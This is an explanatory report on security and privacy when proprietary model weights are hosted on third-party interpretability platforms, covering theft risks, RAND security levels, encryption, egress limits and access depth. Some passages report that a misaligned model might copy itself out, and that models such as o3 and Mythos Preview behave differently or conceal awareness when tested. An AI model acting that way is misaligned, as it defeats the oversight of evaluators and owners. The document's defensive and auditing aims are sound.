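# Hosting Proprietary Model Weights on a Third-Party Analysis Platform: Security and Privacy Obligations

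## Model files, the services that analyse them, and who might steal them

Hosting proprietary model weights on a third-party analysis platform means that a company (the owner) gives a copy of its trained neural network to an outside firm (the host), which runs the network on its own computers to inspect, test or change it. Owners do this because even a network's developers cannot tell from its numbers why it behaves as it does, and building and running the tools to find out takes specialists. To do this work, the host needs the same file that a thief would want.

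### What a model file contains

A neural network turns an input (a sentence, a heart scan, a stretch of DNA) into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as the billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge.

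A model file stores the weights along with the information needed to load them. In Safetensors, a common format, the first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The raw numbers fill the rest of the file. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the format has no executable content. Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, designed it to replace pickle, an older format that can run code when somebody opens the file.

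A model file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (mlsysim, 2026) gives 140 gigabytes for Meta's model, which has seventy billion weights at two bytes each. Rounding each weight to four bits, or half a byte, shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes and lowers accuracy by a few per cent. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, reported 958.52 gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights, or a little under one byte per weight. A modern network can easily transfer files of these sizes. At ten gigabits per second, 140 gigabytes take just under two minutes to copy, and the 35-gigabyte version fits on a USB stick.

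A copied model gives the same outputs as the original because nothing in its weights ties them to the owner's machines. The owner's file stays in place, so no missing file reveals the theft. Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief also needs the architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in the model's calculations. RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights, and an owner who wants an analysis has to supply it to the host anyway. Whoever runs a copy can also remove its safeguards, and the owner cannot recall it.

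### What an analysis service does with the file

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, has described its work in unusual detail. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) covers a run on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model whose weights are public, so no secret was at stake. The engineers loaded the weights across eight graphics processors, fed the model three billion tokens of text, and recorded one layer's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an output. Ten eight-processor machines together can finish such a run in about six hours. The compressed recordings took up about 33 terabytes, more than thirty times the size of the file Willison measured for an earlier version of the model.

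The engineers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the recordings. This second network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features, many of which match a concept a person can name. The engineers could change the model's written reasoning by turning features up or down while the model ran.

Other analyses use the same loaded file. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists probes (small classifiers that read one property off the activations), causal analysis and data attribution among the tools of Silico, Goodfire's commercial platform. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes another Goodfire method, which removes components one at a time to see which affect the output. An analyst can also scan for backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a secret trigger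 brings out. Editing the model is another option, and it produces a new set of weights that needs as much protection as the first. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* also describes diagnostic health checks and an AI agent that plans and runs the experiments. On such a platform, partly autonomous software handles a customer's model alongside the host's staff.

Customers of model-analysis services range from software companies to hospitals and research institutes. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute (a biology research centre) and Prima Mente, whose model looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* also describes work on a heart-ultrasound model and work for a robotics team. ObjectSecurity sells its product FortiLayer to security teams. The company says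 FortiLayer examines models layer by layer, looks for risks in third-party components and produces a written record of what it finds. Smaller model owners can now afford some of these services too. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* puts the price of Silico at $1,000 a month per enterprise seat, while research engagements can easily reach seven figures.

By the end of a project a host holds much more than the file it received:

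- The model file, plus whatever copies the work creates: backups, temporary files and edited versions.
- The prompts and datasets that the owner sends for the tests. For a medical model these may be patient records.
- Access keys, if the host's software fetches files from the owner's storage. A thief who finds a working key may be able to skip the host's copy and go to the owner's.
- Activations. Goodfire's pipeline labels each recording with the text and position it came from, because the analysis is useless otherwise, and so the store leads back to the inputs.
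- Probes, features and reports. A report on how a model fails is also a set of instructions for making it fail.

In November 2026, the American start-up Fireworks AI disclosed that intruders had accessed some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*).

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Some analyses can be done without the model file. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and may allow further training on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines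 grey-box access differently. For investigators of an incident, it means access to the logs, prompts and configuration around a model, but none of its internals. A contract that promises "grey-box access" should therefore define the term.

Most outside evaluations are black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits need more access. An owner accepts the risk of white-box access because black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which can remain inactive through any number of test questions. Tracing a fault to its cause inside the network, or repairing it there, also requires white-box access.

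Black-box access also carries some risk, since an attacker with enough queries can train an imitation of the model or, in principle, work out its weights. But either attack takes much more time and effort than copying a file, which takes minutes.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

The usual terms for describing the threat come from the same RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It draws on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine groups. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and the military seizure of a data centre. The researchers found evidence that the great majority had been used in practice. The specialists scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), against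 an average technology company with ordinary defences. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes and feasible for the two stronger ones.

A system at each security level can probably stop the attacker class of the same number, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
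| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Sensitive data stay internal; access logs; multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies; review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying; suppliers as secure as the owner; two independent layers of security |
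| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on output rate; computing on encrypted memory; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The benchmarks are a calibration aid, and RAND says they are not a compliance regime. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed on how many people can safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. Uploading the weights adds the host's engineers to the number of people with access.

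RAND wrote for companies at the frontier of AI, so others need to adapt its security scale. The maker of a heart-ultrasound model probably has more to fear from competitors and extortionists than from a state's top-priority operation, so SL2 or SL3 is the relevant target. RAND's assumption that model files are large enough to make theft comparatively easy to notice also fails for smaller models, because a 35-gigabyte file does not stand out much among a busy platform's transfers.

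### From the RAND scale to the SL5 standard

RAND judged in a 2024 study that SL5 was not yet achievable. Most of the follow-up work has aimed to make it achievable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the study's lead author, proposed a national programme to reach it. A non-profit SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI laboratories, chip providers and data-centre operators among its participants. In May, the task force's co-lead, Thiergart (2025), estimated in *Security* that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This was her own impression, since the companies publish no such ratings. She added that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops.

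The task force's first draft standard followed in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times, such as those for buildings and chips.

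The draft puts the laboratory's work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network it sets apart "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines, each in a single building. ("Enclave" more commonly means a protected region of a computer's memory.) Software may access the most sensitive weights only inside these enclaves, so work on a model's internals has to happen there. The draft bans interactive coding inside them, and every program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs. This would slow down researchers who usually try something, look at the result and try again. A platform reachable over the internet could not receive a model protected this way.

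A physical cap on outgoing data is the last line of defence. At an illustrative cap of one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to leak out, 140 gigabytes about 13 days, and 35 gigabytes a little over three days. Goodfire's 33 terabytes of activations would take more than eight years, so recordings on that scale would have to stay beside the model. RAND's specialists argued heatedly over such caps, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

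Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models among the possible insiders, since a misaligned or compromised model might try to copy itself to an outside system. The draft does not yet contain measures specific to that threat.

### The weakest copy

Two of RAND's 38 attack vectors apply almost exactly to a third-party host. The first is "additional (less secure) copies", as when attackers took Uber's user data from backups outside its main systems. The second is vendors with access to information, as when intruders used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of records at the US government's personnel office. RAND concludes that comprehensive security around the main copy does not help if a worse-protected copy exists elsewhere. If an owner at SL3 uploads a model to a host at SL2, the model is therefore protected only at SL2.

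Strictly, the position is slightly worse, because the risks add up. Suppose the owner has a 1 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year and the host, independently, has a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them loses the weights is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or about 6 per cent. Even a host with better security than the owner adds a little risk for as long as it keeps the file, so the total depends on how long the host keeps the file as well as how well it protects it.

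### Three ways to arrange the work

One view is that the owner should upload the weights to a well-secured host, which keeps them apart from other customers' files and deletes them when the work is done. Another is that the weights should stay with the owner and the analysis tools should be brought to them. Verdantix already lists a version of Silico that runs on a customer's own infrastructure. A third view is that an outside host is acceptable if its hardware prevents it from reading what it processes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* divides the parties to such a computation into the model's owner, the data's owner and the service provider, and the provider is the party that must not be able to read the material.

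Supporters of the three views disagree partly about facts. They dispute whether a platform with many customers can confine a hostile file, or hostile code, from one of them, and whether suppliers of this kind have been breached often and badly enough to deter an owner. Other disputes concern law and proof: whether weights can count as personal data, what the host owes the owner by contract and statute, and whether an auditor's report or a deletion certificate is good evidence that the host kept its promises.

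## The case for uploading weights to a well-secured host

An owner who wants to know why its model fails, or whether someone has planted a backdoor in it, needs an analysis of the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* rates white-box access as the most accurate basis for an evaluation because it gives evaluators many more methods. Few owners could do this analysis themselves. Goodfire's engineers had to modify a program for running large models before they could record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking at a useful speed. At 100 tokens a second, recording three billion tokens' worth would have taken about a year. The modified program handled 14,000 a second on one eight-processor machine, which cuts the time to two and a half days. A hospital that needs one such analysis has little reason to build and maintain this software,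 while a specialist can spread the cost over all its customers.

Even the richest model owners use outside specialists. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had engaged Goodfire and three evaluation groups, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, to examine its models. OpenAI had earlier discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is sending its researchers to work inside OpenAI, so this is better evidence for hiring outsiders than for uploading weights to them. But a start-up that rents its processors by the hour may have no secure research cluster where outside researchers could work.

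Outsiders also notice problems that insiders miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites tests in which British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. It also argues that auditors who have examined several developers' models can recognise patterns and pass on remedies. A platform with many customers should be able to do the same, provided it can share the lessons without revealing its customers' secrets.

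### Whether a specialist guards files better than a small owner

Much of the cost of good security is fixed. RAND's benchmark for SL2, the level meant to stop professional hackers making moderate efforts, includes qualified security staff who are always available, outside reviews and rewards for people who report flaws. In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security and related roles. A twenty-person start-up with the same proportion would have one such employee, who could not always be available. A host can share a full team among its customers. It can also afford an independent audit of its controls, such as the one Goodfire completed in 2026 with no exceptions, although what such audits prove is a separate matter.

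Supporters of uploading can argue that, although every extra copy of the weights adds risk, in-house analysis needs a working copy too. The owner's researchers will probably put that copy on machines set up for convenience. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, a rule that a small research team can easily break under deadline pressure. For such an owner, uploading may replace a badly guarded research copy with a better guarded one.

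However, a host that holds fifty companies' models is a more attractive target than any one of those companies, so attackers will put more effort into breaching it. The host therefore needs much better security than its average customer.

Supporters also note that companies already trust outsiders with their secrets. Auditors read confidential accounts, and penetration testers (hackers hired to attack a company's systems) learn where its defences are weak. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite outside team with access to the company's design and code. Cloud providers are the closest precedent because they hold entire weight files. Anthropic lets partners run its models in their own environments and requires them to have security controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor login, integrity checks, audit logs, protection against insiders and separation from other customers' systems.

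None of these precedents is exact. A penetration tester normally leaves with a report, and a cloud provider can store a file for years without looking inside it, but an analysis host has to open the model and let its staff experiment on it. The case for uploading therefore depends on what the host does with the file each day. The rest of this section follows the 140-gigabyte model described earlier from arrival to deletion.

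### Arrival and storage

Before transferring any data, the owner's machine and the host's machine should each prove their identity with a digital certificate. Otherwise an attacker could imitate the host's upload page and receive the weights, or use a stolen customer password to upload a malicious file in that customer's name.

The owner computes a hash of the weight file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The owner signs the hash and sends it separately from the file. The host computes the hash of the file it received and compares the two. If they match, nobody altered the weights in transit, for example to add a backdoor. The host can repeat the check each time it loads the model, which also detects tampering in storage. A matching hash does not mean the file is harmless, so the host should open it only in an isolated job.

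Encryption protects the weights in transit and on disk. A common design for storage encrypts the file with a random data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key unique to the tenant. To open the file, the host must first use the tenant key to decrypt the data key. Someone who steals a disk or a forgotten backup therefore gets only unreadable bytes, and someone who obtains one tenant's key cannot use it to open another tenant's model.

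Where possible, the owner should hold the tenant key in a key service that it controls. The host then has to send a request to that service each time it opens the file. The owner gets its own log of these requests and can refuse them. If the owner suspects a break-in at the host, it can cut off access to the stored file within seconds, without waiting for the host to act.

Processors compute on decrypted numbers, though, so the weights are unencrypted in the host's memory while a job runs. The owner's key controls when the host can open the file, but not what the host does with the weights afterward, and an intruder who takes over a running job can read them without any key. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want future AI chips to store keys in a part the surrounding computer cannot read, and to decrypt data only inside the chip.

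### Recorded uploads and post-quantum key exchange

A spy on the network can record an encrypted upload today and keep it until someone learns how to decrypt it, and storing 140 gigabytes costs almost nothing. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later.

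The vulnerable part of the connection is the key exchange at the start. The two machines have never shared a secret, so they agree on one over the open network, using a mathematical problem that an eavesdropper cannot solve in any reasonable time. They then use that secret as the key to encrypt the file with a conventional cipher. Anyone who records the connection and later finds a way to solve the problem can work out the key and read the whole file, even if the host has deleted its copy. Encrypting the file beforehand with a separate key helps only if that key does not travel over a connection with the same weakness.

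Until recently, the main worry about today's usual key exchanges was that quantum computers could break them once engineers can build large enough ones. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so an owner cannot check whether the weaknesses affect a particular connection. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

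An owner has to compare how long the weights must stay secret with how long the key exchange will remain secure. The first period varies a great deal. A writing assistant may lose most of its commercial value within a couple of years, while a leak of a medical model that has memorised patient records could embarrass those patients for the rest of their lives. The December findings make the second period harder to estimate, and they mean that an attack might not need a quantum computer. For any model whose secrecy matters for more than a few years, post-quantum key exchange adds little overhead and guards against a loss that nobody could reverse.

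MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* describes a theoretical quantum attack, disclosed by Anthropic on 30 November, on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, including ML-KEM, the standard for key exchange. Specialists told Fortune that a practical attack remained very far off and that organisations should keep moving to the new standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. One of the specialists, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, recommended hybrid schemes. In a hybrid key exchange, the machines derive the key from both an older method and a post-quantum method, so an eavesdropper has to break both to read recorded traffic.

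The NCSC, Britain's cyber-security agency, advises organisations to adopt post-quantum settings for TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections, and to find out what their cloud provider plans. A host can act now, and should offer a hybrid key exchange for uploads. It should also refuse to fall back to the older method alone, since an attacker who can interfere with the connection might otherwise force it to do so. The host should protect its links to backup sites and its cloud provider in the same way, because the weights cross those too.

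Digital signatures are less urgent for this purpose, because someone who learns to forge one in 2035 cannot alter an upload that finished in 2026. Stored files are also at less risk, because AES, the cipher that usually protects them, does not rely on key exchange. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a shortened version of AES, but the attack does not affect any system in use.

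### Staff access, credentials and approved jobs

Nobody at the host should have access to a customer's weights by default. Anthropic describes using such a system for its own models. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This protects against a bribed or disgruntled employee acting alone, and against an outsider who has stolen one employee's account.

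Requiring a colleague to approve each access request protects less well against people whose work regularly requires access. Anthropic's report classes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights as a "sophisticated insider", and excludes the risk from such people from what ASL-3 covers. Many engineers at an analysis host fit that description. A colleague who approves ten requests a day may also start approving them without reading them.

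The host can also give analysts tools in place of files, as RAND's SL3 benchmark recommends. An analyst can then train a probe or switch off a component through the platform's interface, which has no command for downloading the weights. Fewer people then need direct access, and each remaining request for it is easier to notice. Cryptography can also enforce the two-person rule. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting the secret that unlocks the weights so that two people each hold a part that is useless alone. If the owner keeps one part, the host's staff cannot unlock the weights without the owner's agreement.

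Programs also need credentials, and these often last far too long. A permanent access key left in a log file can still work months later, while one that expires after an hour and opens only one file gives a thief very little time. This matters most when the host fetches the model from the owner's storage. The owner should issue a temporary link to the model file, never a key to the whole storage account. At one gigabit per second, 140 gigabytes take about 19 minutes to transfer, so a one-hour link is long enough.

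The host should decrypt the uploaded weights only for an approved job. The request should state which model, code and data the job will use and what results it will produce. When the job ends, the host clears the weights from memory. This blocks unapproved code from reaching the weights and shortens the time they are exposed. If a project needs twenty hours of computing in a month, the weights are readable for less than 3 per cent of that month.

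Strict approval slows research, as the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding would. A host aiming for SL2 or SL3 can relax this by approving a fixed set of tools and letting analysts combine them freely. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker can smuggle data out by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone. The host therefore also needs to limit how much data can leave.

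### Limits on egress

An egress limit caps the data that can leave a system over the network. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, however they broke in. The limit therefore works even if the host did not predict the method of attack.

Transferring 140 gigabytes (1,120 gigabits) out at 10 gigabits per second takes 112 seconds. The table gives the times for several files at three rate limits.

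| What leaves | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventy billion weights at four bits each | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 47 minutes | 35 days |
| The same model at two bytes per weight | 140 GB | 112 seconds | 3.1 hours | 140 days |
| A trillion-weight model | 959 GB | 13 minutes | 21 hours | 2.6 years |
| Goodfire's recorded activations | 33 TB | 7.3 hours | 31 days | 90 years |

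No security team can investigate an alarm in 112 seconds. Three hours may be enough if somebody is on duty. With 140 days, even a team that checks only once a month has several chances to notice the theft. Anthropic wants to lower its own limits until stealing the weights before anyone notices becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has already compromised much of its system. It calls its current limits preliminary, but says introducing them forced it to learn where its data was going, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

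To work, the cap must limit the total data transferred over days and weeks as well as the speed at any moment. It must also sit on equipment that an intruder inside the analysis system cannot reconfigure, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it. A network cap does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression weakens such limits, so a host should set them with a wide margin.

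These limits suit some services much better than others. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is far larger than the outputs that must leave the protected area, and they call for other controls where it is not. The assumption holds for a chatbot, whose answers take only about four bytes per token, but not for a service that exports activations. Goodfire's recordings came to about 11,000 bytes per token for a single layer. To send the whole set to a customer within a week, a host would have to allow about 440 megabits per second. At that speed, a thief could copy out the 140-gigabyte model in 43 minutes, and the theft would look much like normal traffic.

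Access to activations also makes it easier to reverse engineer a model, and potentially to recover some of its weights, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A host that exports large recordings of activations may therefore give away part of what the cap should protect.

The practical solution is to keep the recordings next to the model and analyse them there. The host can train its sparse autoencoder inside the protected area and send out only the findings. A written report with charts takes up a few megabytes, well under a cap of one gigabyte a day. Customers can explore the activations themselves through the platform's interface, as long as its responses count towards the cap.

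An edited model is harder to return because it is as large as the original. At one gigabyte a day, the transfer would take months. If the edit changed only a small share of the weights, the host can send just those. Otherwise, it needs an exception to the cap. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit. A less strict host could permit a single network transfer to an address fixed in advance, provided that two people have approved it and the file is encrypted so that only the owner can open it.

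### The retention date

The owner and the host should agree on a deletion date before the upload, before either gets used to the file being there. Deleting the file early protects against later break-ins. In the earlier example, a host had a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year. If the risk is constant over time, keeping the file for only one month reduces that chance to about 0.4 per cent.

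A short retention period also strengthens the egress limit. With a cap of one gigabyte a day and deletion after 30 days, at most 30 gigabytes can leave while the host has the file. That is about a fifth of the 140-gigabyte model, and a thief with that much does not have a working copy. But it is most of the 35-gigabyte version, so a small model needs a lower cap or earlier deletion. At 200 megabytes a day, only 6 gigabytes could leave in 30 days.

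The deletion date must cover everything the work has produced: decrypted temporary files, edited versions, recorded activations and backups. Backups are the easiest to overlook, because companies design them to survive deletion. If each tenant has a separate key, the owner can destroy its own and make every copy that depends on it unreadable, including any the host has forgotten. Copies that someone saved in decrypted form would remain readable, and proving that none exist is much harder than destroying a key.

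Keeping the file on the host in case the customer returns saves little time, because uploading it again at ten gigabits per second takes less than two minutes.

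## The case for leaving the weights with their owner

Every safeguard on an uploaded model protects a second copy of the weights. If the owner never sends that copy, nobody can steal it from a host or record the upload and decrypt it years later, and the owner has no deletion to verify. In the earlier example, the owner's yearly risk would stay near 1 per cent instead of rising to about 6 per cent, as long as the analysis itself doesn't create a new way for the weights to leak.

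Even carefully chosen outsiders have leaked a model. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

### Bringing the analyst to the model

The owner can install the analyst's software in its own data centre or cloud account. Goodfire already offers a version of Silico that works this way. In a careful installation, the owner checks the package's signature and runs it on machines with no internet access. The software loads the weights, records activations and trains its probes on those machines, and the owner's staff inspect the results before anything leaves. Even recordings as large as Goodfire's 33 terabytes can stay on the owner's network.

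The analysts then have to write software for a model they cannot see. Casper and colleagues describe a workaround in which the owner gives the analysts full access to a mock model and mock data. The analysts develop their tests on the mock, then submit the tests to run on the real model. A public model with the same architecture could serve as the mock. Errors that appear only with the real weights require another submission.

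Analysts can also travel to the owner and work in a clean room, a controlled space from which they cannot take files. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* collects suitable rules from other industries, under which the owner screens and escorts visitors, gives them accounts that switch off automatically, and bans wireless connections on their devices. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds the "clean team", a practice from company takeovers in which a few people see the confidential material and stay out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

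Analysts working on site can experiment directly with the weights, but they still leave with what they remember. *Expanding External Access* warns that evaluators who serve several developers could carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues think a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

The third arrangement is remote grey-box access, in which the owner runs the model on its own servers and lets the analyst request chosen internals. For example, the analyst might send a thousand sentences and receive only their activations at layer 20. A more permissive interface lets the analyst submit whole programs, such as a script that trains a probe. The owner's server runs the script and returns only the trained probe.

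Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box access" when an analyst can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. In their view, this allows every other technique that full white-box access allows. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was a narrow early example, since customers could change the model's weights without receiving them. A general version is much harder to build, and Casper and colleagues describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem.

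### How much access an analysis needs

An owner could avoid most of this trouble by keeping the weights and letting the analyst send queries and read the answers. Casper and colleagues argue that such black-box access leaves too many problems undiscovered. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think of. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain itself does not help much, because its explanations often do not match how it reached the answer.

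An analyst with access to the model's internals can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. The analyst can then use them to search directly for inputs that make the model fail. Retraining the model on a few examples can also reveal harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be tailoring its answers to each user's politics. With black-box tests, an analyst can only collect cases in which it did not. With access to activations, the analyst can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably does not represent the user's politics. That is better evidence against tailoring than any number of harmless answers, though it is not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

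The case for deeper access has become stronger since Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, because models now often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when researchers deleted remarks about being in a test from the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 writes before it answers, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, probes of the activations found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of only 0.8 per cent. An evaluator who read only the model's text would have missed most of it.

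Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have activations and "steerable endpoints", interfaces that let them suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness. Apollo makes its money from evaluations and stands to gain from wider access, but the Mythos figures come from the model's developer.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the advantages of black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit and less risky than deeper access. It also notes that the results show how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access is enough for many owners. For example, a hospital that only wants to know how often a model misreads heart scans does not need access to the model's internals.

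*Frontier AI Auditing* ties the depth of access to how much confidence an audit should give. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels for frontier AI companies. Its cost figures are rough estimates, and its readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus the model's written reasoning and word scores | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
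| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box; internal safety documents; staff interviews | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box; training data; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

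At AAL-1, the auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. Only AAL-4 is designed to catch a company determined to deceive its auditors. These levels describe audits of whole companies, so a start-up that wants one model checked for backdoors would need a far less extensive audit.

The scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* does not require owners to transfer their weights. For sensitive material, the paper recommends secure evaluation environments, monitored devices or work on the company's premises. An owner can therefore give an auditor years of white-box access while keeping the only copies of the weights.

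### RUSI's ratings of the risks

Hurel and colleagues wrote their May 2026 paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on consultations and three online workshops, which involved 39 experts in total. Google supported the project. The paper covers outside evaluations of closed frontier models and excludes models with niche uses, so the maker of a heart-ultrasound model should treat it as a checklist.

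The paper distinguishes seven categories of risk:

- Model theft includes copying the weights and training an imitation on the model's outputs.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one.
- Model manipulation means altering the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- A jailbreak gets round the model's safety controls without changing the model.
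- Accidental exposure is a leak that nobody intended.
- Credential compromise is the theft of an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence means that access continues after the agreed period.

The paper's access–risk matrix rates how far each kind of access contributes to each risk, and adds weaponisation (use of the model to do real harm) as a possible outcome. "High" means the access is a main mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps the attack. The table below gives the ratings for reading and for changing a model's internals, with some of the controls the paper recommends.

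| Risk | Reading internals | Changing internals | Owner's controls | Joint controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Medium | Enclaves; systems that block export | Session logs; staff screening; data-destruction clauses |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | Not rated | Interfaces limited to the task; review of query patterns | Ban on logging outputs to train an imitation |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | High | None listed separately | None listed separately |
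| Jailbreak | Medium | High | Isolated fine-tuning | Time limits on testing; disclosure agreements |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High | Access tiers based on clearance | Vetting; prompt reports of dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | High | Medium | Enclaves; secure handling environments | Training; incident notification |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions | Monitoring; security assessment of the evaluator |
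| Access persistence | Not rated | High | Automatic expiry of credentials | Termination checklists; search for dormant accounts |

Hurel and colleagues rate the power to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access overall, though they call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. An owner can reduce that danger by letting analysts edit a disposable copy on the owner's machines. The owner then checks the edits and applies them itself.

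Even query access receives a medium rating for theft risk. Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk, but they oppose a blanket restriction because an evaluator with too little access may miss the faults it should find. They want protections that match each evaluation's risks. Their paper supports careful access more than any one location for the weights.

The matrix also does not show owners how much remote access would reduce the risk of theft. It puts activations and weights in the same row, so the "high" rating for theft covers both an analyst who can download the model file and one who sees the activations of a single layer. How much safer the second case is depends on how easily someone can work out weights from activations.

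### Recovering weights from activations

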